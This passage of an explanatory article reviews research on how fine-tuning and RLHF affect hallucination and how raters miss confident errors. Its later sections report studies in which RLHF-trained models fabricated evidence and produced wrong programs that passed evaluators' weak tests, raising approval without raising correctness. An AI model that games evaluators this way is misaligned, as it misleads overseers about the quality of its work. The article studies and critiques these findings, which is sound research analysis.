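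The TruthfulQA results offer some support for this explanation. In one version of the test, the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. Automatic scoring rated 85% of the largest supervised model's answers as true, but only 21% as both true and informative. About 65% of its answers were true but uninformative, compared with about 30% of InstructGPT's. Without the instruction, these shares were 24% for the supervised model and 2% for InstructGPT. These are short answers to general questions, so they do not show how much the supervised model wrote when summarizing a customer's document.

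Another possibility is that preference training did increase hallucination, because the ranking instructions put helpfulness first and could have rewarded fuller answers that strayed from the source. The published figures can't distinguish this from the other explanations. But they show that OpenAI got a low hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks without any preference training, so the fall from 41% to 21% is weak evidence that preference training reduced hallucination.

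### How imitation could teach a model to invent

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the InstructGPT researchers, took almost the opposite view in an April 2023 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that imitation causes hallucination and that reinforcement learning can help cure it.

Schulman compared a pretrained model to a store of connected facts that fine-tuning teaches the model to use, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi". If the model already has this fact, it learns to output facts it has stored. Another example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the film was not in the pretraining data, the model learns to produce a plausible title without having the fact, even though the example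 is correct.

Goldberg argued that training a model on an answer it does not know can have two effects. The model may memorize that answer, which is harmless but does not help with other questions. Or it may learn a general habit of giving specific answers to similar questions, whether or not it has the facts. Developers want training to generalize, so they risk the second effect.

The people who write example answers cannot easily avoid this because they do not know which facts a particular model has learned. The same problem arises when a developer trains a small model on answers from a larger one. The larger model will supply facts the smaller one lacks, and may decline questions the smaller one could have answered. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more for this reason.

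A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's results contradicted the theory, since the supervised model had the lowest hallucination rate. But Goldberg had limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. OpenAI measured hallucination on closed-domain tasks, in which the prompt supplies the facts. A faithful summary written by a person gives the model an example of using only the information in the prompt. Imitation could therefore reduce hallucination in summaries and increase it in answers from memory.

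### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

Controlled experiments have since tested the theory. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first identified which facts the model already had. They asked it each question ten times, each time with a different set of sample questions, and collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones each time. They labelled a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for about 36% of the questions.

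They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested each copy on new questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. With training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its accuracy was lower the more of them there had been. A simple formula fitted the results well:

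accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. The formula predicts 44.2% accuracy for a model that has learned a set of entirely known facts and 28.6% if the facts are all unknown.

The damage extended to facts that the original model had reliably got right. When models were trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on these questions fell from 95.6% with early stopping to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training on a natural mixture of known and unknown facts did far less harm, with overall accuracy of 43.5% with early stopping and 41.8% after 50 epochs. The researchers counted wrong answers to short questions as hallucinations, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model worse at using facts it has. It doesn't directly measure how many details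 a model would invent in a long answer, or show whether 16 epochs was too many for OpenAI's supervised model, since the best stopping point depends on the model and the data.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that when a question is beyond a model's knowledge, the model gives the kind of answer it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model then drifted toward splitting its answers between B and C, whatever the question.

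The same thing happened with trivia. When the training set gave correct answers to every question, the model responded to unfamiliar test questions with more and more wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. A model trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but without matching them to unfamiliar questions, abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. The "I don't know" examples in the training data therefore have to match what the particular model doesn't know.

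Most of this research uses short questions answered from memory. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that limitation and describes a possible mechanism from other recent work. After a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the words of that fact even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned the name of an obscure town might name it in answers about other places.

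### Using rewards to teach a model when to hedge

Schulman thought that language models could often estimate whether they knew the answer to a simple question. Developers could use supervised examples to teach a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to do so, by rewarding or penalizing each of the model's own answers. Goldberg pointed out that the supervised examples had to come first, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it.

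Kang and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that reinforcement learning can teach a model either to guess or to abstain, depending on the reward. They used two reward schemes, both of which gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The first also took away 3 points for abstaining, and the model increasingly guessed when questions were unfamiliar. The second gave 0 for abstaining, and the model increasingly abstained. Under the second scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

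The researchers in the experiment could check every answer against a key, which is not possible in preference training. According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged that the rankings used in RLHF do not show how much better or more accurate one answer is than another. Raters may also lack the information to find an error, such as a single mistake in 100 lines of code.

InstructGPT learned to hedge, but not always appropriately. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed some likely outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what the model could know. The reward model may have learned to favor answers that sounded uncertain, whether or not uncertainty was appropriate.

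A reward model can be wrong about unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether answers were correct. If all the unfamiliar examples in training were correct, the reward model tended to score any unfamiliar answer as correct. If they were all incorrect, it tended to score any unfamiliar answer as incorrect. Overestimates did more harm than underestimates when the researchers used reward models to train other models, because a model can get a high reward for an invention that the reward model cannot detect. They proposed "conservative" reward models that avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar material, and found that these worked better than standard ones for training models to write biographies and plot summaries.

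### FLAME and the effect of longer answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, examined both stages of training in the same experiments. They began with a pilot study in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies. They trained it on biographies of 500 people, tested it on 183 others and scored the results as percentages with an automated version of FActScore.

The pretrained model's biographies scored 39.1 for accuracy, rising to 55.4 when it could search for information before writing. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the search-assisted biographies taught it to write as if it had a search tool when it didn't, and its score fell to 35.7. Fine-tuning it on its own unaided biographies instead produced a score of 37.9.

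The researchers saw a much larger effect when they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. One set of pairs was meant to favor accuracy by treating answers from the model with search as better than answers from the model without it. Training on these pairs lowered the score to 23.5 and raised false statements to 34.9 per biography. When both answers came from the unaided model and FActScore picked the better one, the score was 41.6, with 20.7 false statements per biography.

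For their main experiment, Lin and colleagues used the larger Llama 2 70B and a wide range of instructions. They trained the standard version first to imitate human answers to 3,200 instructions and then on preferences. Their alternative, FLAME, changed both stages for instructions that call for facts. In the supervised stage, the model imitated answers drawn from its own pretrained knowledge instead of human answers. In the preference stage, it also trained on pairs of answers chosen for accuracy by a system that split answers into statements and checked them against retrieved text.

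The table shows the average number of true and false statements per biography. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred each model to the standard one on a separate set of 805 general instructions.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | True | False | FActScore | Preferred to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with sample biographies in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 | – |
| Supervised on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 | 27.1% |
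| Standard: supervised, then preferences | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 | 50.0% |
| Supervised, then accuracy preferences only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own chat model | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2 | 66.2% |

The supervised stage caused most of the loss in accuracy here, doubling the number of false statements. OpenAI found the opposite in 2022, but it measured closed-domain tasks, whereas these models wrote biographies from memory.

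Standard preference training then increased false statements by another 31% and true ones by 17%. The biographies became 22% longer, but the share of false statements hardly changed. On a set of factual questions from the general instructions, the FActScore improved from 38.6 to 41.6, while false statements rose from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer. A developer who looked only at the claim-level rate would miss this increase and conclude that preference training had helped.

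FLAME reduced false statements by 19% compared with the standard method and slightly increased true ones, with no loss in general helpfulness. The FLAME model still produced about twice as many false statements as the pretrained model, and more than half the statements in its biographies were false. Some of the improvement came from writing less. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one.

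The experiments provide only limited evidence about human feedback because people wrote the supervised examples but did not supply the preferences. In the standard method, the model judged its own answers. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained on proprietary data, made the most false statements, and the AI judge liked its answers best, but it differs from the other models in too many ways to show which part of its training caused these results.

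### Training directly for factual accuracy

If human preferences are a poor guide to truth, developers can replace them with a factual check. In his doctoral dissertation, Eric Mitchell argued that annotators often choose the more eloquent answer over the more factual one, and he developed two ways to train for accuracy without human labels. Tian and colleagues introduced a closely related method, factuality tuning, in 2023. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, an automatic system estimates which is the most accurate, and DPO trains the model to prefer that answer. Because the model wrote the preferred answer itself, it isn't trained to imitate facts it doesn't have.

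Lin and colleagues tested a similar approach, which appears in the table as training on accuracy preferences only. Compared with standard preference training, it removed 11.1 false statements per biography at the cost of 4.8 true ones. On the factual questions, it removed 15.6 false statements and 5.4 true ones. That may be a good trade for medical information, but the AI judge preferred this model to the standard one only 40.8% of the time on general instructions. FLAME avoided most of this cost by applying accuracy training only to instructions that needed facts. When the researchers applied it to every instruction instead, the FActScore rose from 45.0 to 46.8, but the preference rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. (Both versions started from the ordinary supervised model rather than FLAME's.)

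More precise checking did not always help either. Lin and colleagues tried to exclude sentences with nothing to verify, such as "Of course", from the accuracy score. The FActScore fell to 42.9, probably because the classifier that picked out factual sentences made too many mistakes.

Since 2025, researchers have applied factual rewards to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Developers often train these models on mathematics and code, where a computer can easily check the final answer. Rewarding only the final answer may leave false statements in the reasoning uncorrected. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a method that splits the reasoning into sentences and uses a language model to check whether supplied evidence supports each one. The total reward combines these checks with a score for the final answer, so a right answer reached through invented facts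 earns a lower reward.

A further problem with long answers is that a model can improve its accuracy by saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that rewarding detail as well as accuracy would still give high marks to a model that ignored the question and recited facts it was sure of, so the paper's method also rewards relevance. VeriScore, an automatic method for checking long answers, can take several minutes on a single response, which is a serious obstacle when training requires many thousands of them.

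*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the trade-off as a formula. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true. Recall is the share of all the correct and relevant facts that the answer includes. Leaving aside a third term, the ideal reward is:

reward = α × recall + β × precision

Suppose a question has ten relevant facts. A cautious answer gives two of them and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.2. A fuller answer gives eight of them along with four false claims, so its precision is 0.67 and its recall is 0.8. If both measures have a weight of 1, the fuller answer scores higher, by 1.47 to 1.2. If precision counts three times as much as recall, the cautious answer scores higher, by 3.2 to 2.8. The developer's choice of weights therefore determines how many false claims are acceptable in exchange for a more complete answer.

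Nobody can list every relevant fact for an open question, so the method instead builds a checklist of verified facts that the original model can already express, and rewards the trained model for including them. This addresses Schulman's concern, since the model is rewarded for using facts it can already express rather than for reproducing facts it lacks. The researchers prepare the checklist in advance and use a separate reward model to score truthfulness, which avoids slow searches during training.

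*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) continues in the same direction. Systems such as FActScore check the claims in an answer but not whether the answer leaves out information it should include. The proposed reward therefore uses a separate rubric for each question, listing the information a good answer should cover, so a model can no longer score well with a single safe sentence. The rubrics draw on a reference document when there is one. Without one, the reward could favor answers that repeat an error in the rubric.

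## Confident wording and raters' sense of accuracy

Preference training can discourage invention only if raters notice invented details and give those answers lower scores. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that factual errors had little influence on ratings of overall quality. Raters also reported fewer errors when a model sounded sure of itself, although the researchers' own check suggested that those answers contained more.

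### Two groups of raters

The researchers recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. One group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or repeating itself. Two of the ten concern hallucination. An answer has a factuality error if it makes a statement that is false whatever the prompt says, and an inconsistency if it misrepresents or changes information in the prompt. A separate group gave the same answers an overall quality score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

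The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions based on specifications, and answers to how-to questions. The four models were Falcon 40B, MPT 30B, and two sizes of Command, a commercial model from Cohere, where all three researchers worked or had worked. Including human-written reference answers, there were 900 answers. Raters saw two answers at a time, and four raters judged each one. The researchers used the majority judgment for errors.

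To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes replaced one of the two answers with an answer to a different prompt. Raters scored the replacement lower more than 97% of the time. This rules out random clicking, but it doesn't show that raters would notice a wrong date, which is much harder to spot than an answer about the wrong subject.

Agreement was lowest for factual errors, at 0.64 on a measure called Gwet's AC1, and highest for refusals, at 0.94. AC1 has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If raters flag an average share q of answers, then:

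chance agreement = 2 × q × (1 − q)

The researchers describe an AC1 of 0.64 as good, but AC1 tends to be high when most answers go unflagged. Two raters who each flagged a random 16% of answers would agree on 73% of them and have an AC1 of 0.63, though their kappa would be zero. The 0.64 therefore doesn't show that raters were finding the same factual errors.

The raters also worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both answers and the prompt, which could be a whole news article, check facts on Wikipedia or Google as instructed, and judge every kind of error.

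### How much factual errors lowered the quality score

The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score from the other group, using a regression of this form:

predicted score = baseline − (w₁ × refusal) − (w₂ × factual error) − (w₃ × inconsistency) − …

Each error term is 1 if raters flagged that error and 0 if they did not, so each weight w is the number of points that error takes off the score. They used Lasso regression, which pushes small weights to zero and keeps only the errors that clearly help to predict the score.

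Six of the ten kinds of error kept a weight. Refusals counted against an answer the most, and factual errors and inconsistencies counted much less, even though refusals were less common. Across the five sources of answers, raters flagged refusals in 1.9% of answers on average, factual errors in 6.0% and inconsistencies in 5.7%. The four kinds with no weight were the rarest, so the result provides little evidence about whether raters would mind, for example, a harmful answer.

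Falcon illustrates the problem. Raters flagged inconsistencies in 8.1% of its answers, compared with 4.4% for the larger Command model, yet Falcon had the higher average quality score, 3.79 against 3.59. A developer choosing between them on quality alone would have picked the one that raters caught misrepresenting the prompt more often. (Falcon had slightly fewer factual errors, and with about 180 answers from each model, some of these differences may be chance.)

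Factual errors may have a low weight because raters notice false statements but don't mind them much, or because they never notice them. The second reason seems likely to be important here, because nobody asked the quality group to check facts, and its members, paid £0.30 a pair, typically spent less than 90 seconds on two answers. The regression also relies on the first group's flags, so if those raters missed a false statement, the answer counts as accurate, which can make the estimated weight on factual errors too low.

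The raters who checked for errors also gave each answer an overall score afterwards, and these scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the other group's scores were. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors made people give them more weight. If they are right, a developer could get raters to weigh errors more heavily simply by asking them to check facts before ranking answers. But the same people supplied the flags and the scores, so a rater who disliked an answer may have both flagged it and marked it down.

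The swapped answers came from the same models as the genuine ones, so their factual claims should have been equally accurate. But raters flagged them for factual errors more often, despite instructions to ignore the prompt when judging facts. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer, which then influences how they judge its specific faults.

### The assertiveness experiment

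To test whether tone affects these judgments, the researchers added instructions, which raters did not see, to the prompts. One told the model to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if it did not know the subject. Another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. A third asked for simple language, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for complex language with technical terms. A fifth set of answers had no added instruction.

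The researchers collected 1,500 new answers and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. They dropped the human-written references and added Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF. A third group of raters scored each answer for assertiveness and complexity, and their scores confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

A change in tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. They left refusals out of the comparison, because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The table shows the share of answers with each kind of error, according to the paid raters and to the researchers.

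| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, raters | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

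The raters found more than three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, while the researchers found half as many in the cautious answers. The cautious answers were therefore the least accurate of the five sets by the raters' count but the most accurate by the researchers'. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

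These figures also give an upper limit on the raters' sensitivity, the share of hallucinated answers they flag. Among answers with factual errors, they correctly flagged at most 57% of the cautious ones, 21% of those written with no added instruction, and 9% of the assertive ones. Their sensitivity would be lower than these limits if some flags were false alarms.

Complexity had less effect. Raters flagged factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, whereas the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. But complex wording seemed to hide repetition, which raters reported in 3.2% of complex answers and the researchers in 15.2%. In assertive answers, the figures were 1.2% and 10.5%. Readers can spot repetition without outside knowledge, so a lack of expertise can't be the only reason raters missed errors.

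### How much weight the comparison can bear

The researchers checked only a small number of answers. Their percentages match counts of 12 factual errors in 59 answers with no added instruction, 6 in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The error rate was 12 percentage points higher for assertive answers than for cautious ones, but the margin of error is about 15 points, so the experiment does not establish a real difference in error rates.

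The evidence that raters undercount errors in general is much stronger. Across all five sets, the researchers' percentages correspond to 58 of 283 answers with factual errors, or about 20%, plus or minus 5 points. The raters' figures average less than 5%.

Raters undercounted factual errors by about 22 points in assertive answers and 5 points in cautious ones. This 17-point difference is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 15 points. For answers with no added instruction, the undercount was 16 points, but there were too few answers to distinguish this from the assertive figure. When the researchers grouped all the answers by how assertive they sounded, regardless of instruction, raters flagged fewer errors in the more assertive ones, which supports the general pattern.

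The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They knew what they were testing and could tell from reading an answer whether its tone was cautious or assertive. They may also have been stricter than the paid raters about what counts as an error. Strictness alone would raise all their figures without reversing the order of cautious and assertive answers, but unconsciously checking assertive answers more closely could reverse it.

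Majority voting probably explains part of the undercount. If each of four raters independently has a 30% chance of catching an error, at least three will catch it only 8% of the time, and they will split evenly 26% of the time. Counting an even split as half a flag, as the first experiment did, gives a combined sensitivity of about 22%, close to the 21% ceiling for answers with no added instruction. At least one of the four would catch the error 76% of the time, so counting every answer that anyone flagged would recover many missed errors. But if each rater independently flagged 5% of sound answers by mistake, this rule would wrongly flag 19% of them.

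### Preference training and assertive models

Hosking and colleagues found that answers that sounded more assertive also received higher quality scores. The correlation with quality was 0.68 for assertiveness, compared with 0.53 for complexity. They point out that the direction of cause is unclear, because better answers may come across as more assertive. If raters reward assertiveness itself, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward it too.

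The researchers compared Llama 2 with the larger Command model. Both had learned from human preferences, but Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores, whereas Meta used RLHF for Llama 2. At the same level of quality, Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive than Command's. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have raised assertiveness more than quality.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The two models, Llama 2 and Command, differ in size, training data and developer, and only Llama 2 received a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest. A proper test would compare one model before and after preference training. Llama 2 also wasn't always assertive. With no added instruction, it answered a question about how to make sloe gin by warning that home production might be illegal and recommending against trying. When told to be authoritative,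 it enthusiastically called the drink a classic and began listing ingredients. Command's tone changed less. This fits the researchers' separate observation that Llama 2 followed style instructions more strongly, which doesn't show that it is more assertive by default.

Command scored as well while sounding less sure, which shows that quality and assertiveness can be separated to some extent. The researchers argue that developers should prefer such "humble" models to ones that are confidently wrong.

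### When the source text is in front of the rater

OpenAI's 2022 hallucination rates came from closed-domain tasks. The closest equivalent here is inconsistency, which raters could check against the prompt without a search engine. They still missed most of it, so supplying the source does not seem to remove the problem. Even if every flag was correct, raters caught at most 58% of the inconsistent answers in the cautious set, 33% in the set with no added instruction, and 13% in the assertive set.

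The percentages above should not be used to correct OpenAI's figures, because the measures and the raters differ. A summary that adds a correct detail from outside the article would break OpenAI's rule, but it need not be an inconsistency, since it doesn't change anything the article said. The inconsistency rates also include how-to questions, which contain almost no text to misrepresent. And OpenAI trained its contractors, so they may well have read more carefully than people completing a pair of answers in under three minutes.

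The reported gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT could depend on how often contractors noticed hallucinations. If 60% of both models' closed-domain answers contained hallucinations, and contractors caught 68% of GPT-3's but only 35% of InstructGPT's, they would have reported rates of 41% and 21%. Those are the rates OpenAI reported, yet the models would have hallucinated equally often. For style to explain the whole gap, contractors would need to have been about half as sensitive to InstructGPT's hallucinations as to GPT-3's. The ceilings in the tone experiment differ by more than that between cautious and assertive answers.

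First impressions could have widened the gap too. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and if OpenAI's contractors behaved like the Prolific raters, they may have flagged some of those answers for hallucination partly because the answers were bad in other ways. On the other hand, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward humility, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged unnecessarily. If hedging makes raters more suspicious, the contractors may have checked InstructGPT's answers more closely. Style could account for some of the difference but probably not all of it, since GPT-3 freely invented statistics and quotations in the published examples.

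The 2023 models are far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are out of date. People's responses to tone depend less on the age of the model, and more recent experiments with chatbot users have found similar effects.

### Credibility among chatbot users

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Pennsylvania State University, who told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent the chatbot one prompt from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who saw a more conversational version of the chatbot were more likely to find the information credible.

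The experiment also varied how participants could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had no such option. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. People who choose to check may already be more skeptical, so the effect of checking is clearest among those who had to click. This suggests that in human evaluations, a written reminder to watch for made-up details may do little unless raters have to look something up.

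Because the chatbot gave everyone false information, the experiment does not show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. The style may instead make them believe every answer a little more. Raters in an evaluation would then flag fewer hallucinations, but they would also flag fewer true answers by mistake.

Müller and colleagues had 193 people write prompts designed to provoke hallucinations and then fill in the questionnaire on perceived reliability. Their replies, converted to scores from −1 to +1, averaged 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for verifiable sources, and 0.09 for freedom from deceptive presentation. Participants were therefore more troubled by the answers' presentation than by their accuracy. This could be because the facts were mostly right or because factual errors were harder to see than missing sources, but it is impossible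 to tell which from the ratings alone.

People don't always check facts when they can. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave people fact-checking tools to use while searching for information with a chatbot. A warmer chatbot still led them to agree with more of its incorrect answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on the person, as some users always checked and others never did. If paid raters differ in the same way, the hallucination rate a small team reports will depend heavily on how many of its members habitually check.

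## When training makes wrong answers harder to catch

Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of answers by adding an instruction. RLHF might have a similar effect without such an instruction, because a model can earn more reward either by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these two possibilities by using tasks with known correct answers and counting how many wrong answers people accepted before and after RLHF.

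### Two tasks and a time limit

The first task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already established which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems. The problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

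The researchers used small open models, Llama 2 7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder 7B for the programs. They fine-tuned each one on example answers and then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in this kind of task.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
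- For programs, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests.

The third reward, based on two tests, was meant to imitate a hurried human rater. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check programs. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. Passing the full set of tests correlated with raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

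For the evaluation, 35 raters from Upwork judged the answers to questions and 10 students judged the programs. The researchers had hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, for example by always agreeing with the model. Raters had three minutes for a question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments. They did not know which model had written an answer, and never judged the same question twice.

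Raters chose one of five confidence levels, from 0% to 100%. The researchers counted anything above 50% as approval, so an unsure rater counted as rejecting the answer.

### Approval rose but correctness did not

Raters approved more answers after training in all three experiments, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The table also shows how often raters misjudged answers overall and the share of wrong answers they accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives sensitivity as defined here, but for wrong answers instead of hallucinated ones.

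| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgments | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 59% to 35% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 53% to 30% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 70% to 52% |

After task-specific training, raters were mistaken 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing. Part of this error rate may come from unsure raters, who were counted as mistaken whenever the model was right. In programming, approval and mistaken judgments rose by almost the same amount. Because correctness stayed nearly constant, almost all the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. An evaluator who relied on approval would have reported a 14-point improvement,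 although the model had hardly improved.

Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance only on questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per experiment, so that neither model had an easier set. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 points, compared with increases of 18 to 24 points. It is therefore fairly certain that false acceptance rose, but not by how much. Most raters showed the effect, with 71% and 76% of those in the two question-answering experiments and 90% of the programming raters making more mistakes with the trained model.

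Raters did not become lazier either. They used the full three minutes for both models' answers to questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the untrained model's (540 seconds).

Training changed the answers. Both models fabricated evidence from the passage, but before training this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the fabricated evidence more plausible. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One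 of these wrong programs passed only 26.8% of the full tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

### Objections to the experiment

The choice of reward is open to question. A program that passes two easy tests and fails the other 32 earns the full reward, so it is no surprise that training produced such programs. In a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible rather than reinforcement learning itself. When the task was answering questions, however, the control model's arguments were often unconvincing and left raters unsure, and unsure ratings counted as rejections. Some of its low false acceptance rate may therefore reflect poor arguments rather than attentive raters.

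The three-minute time limit matters too. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so raters could read only about a fifth of it. With unlimited time, they would presumably have caught more errors from both models. The researchers did not vary the limit, so we don't know whether the gap between the models would have closed. But three minutes is not unusually short for paid rating. The typical rater in Hosking and colleagues' study spent less than that on a pair of answers.

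The tasks also differ from a hallucination test. Raters judged only whether the chosen answer was right, so a right answer counted as correct even if the argument for it included a fabricated quotation. The sensitivities in the table are therefore not estimates of how often OpenAI's contractors noticed invented details in a summary.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll made a more damaging criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that it cut each passage off after 482 tokens during question-answering training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model usually can't work out the right answer and its reward model can't recognize one, so sounding persuasive is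 almost the only way to get more reward. In the programming task, the code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy did not. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a change from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. Shortened passages are therefore only part of the explanation.

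The original researchers replied that these flaws were part of the design, since people with limited time can't check a long article either. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper never mentions the shortened passages or the reward models' missing information, and presents its training as standard practice.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes people this much worse at catching errors, but it is not conclusive, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and used no human raters. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and question only whether this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

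People given the same passages, time limit and pay caught 59% of one model's wrong answers and 35% of another's. This difference matters for evaluation whether or not the training was realistic. An evaluator can't assume that raters will catch the same share of wrong answers from two models just because the raters and instructions are the same.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some related evidence from other training runs. It compares a model before and after RLHF on several tests of misleading language. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more frequent on a marketplace test. The paper measures what the answers contained rather than how many errors people missed, so it is not a replication.

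### Correcting a rate for rater error

If sensitivity and specificity are known, a measured hallucination rate can be corrected. Raters' flags come from two sources, hallucinated answers that they catch and sound answers that they flag by mistake:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

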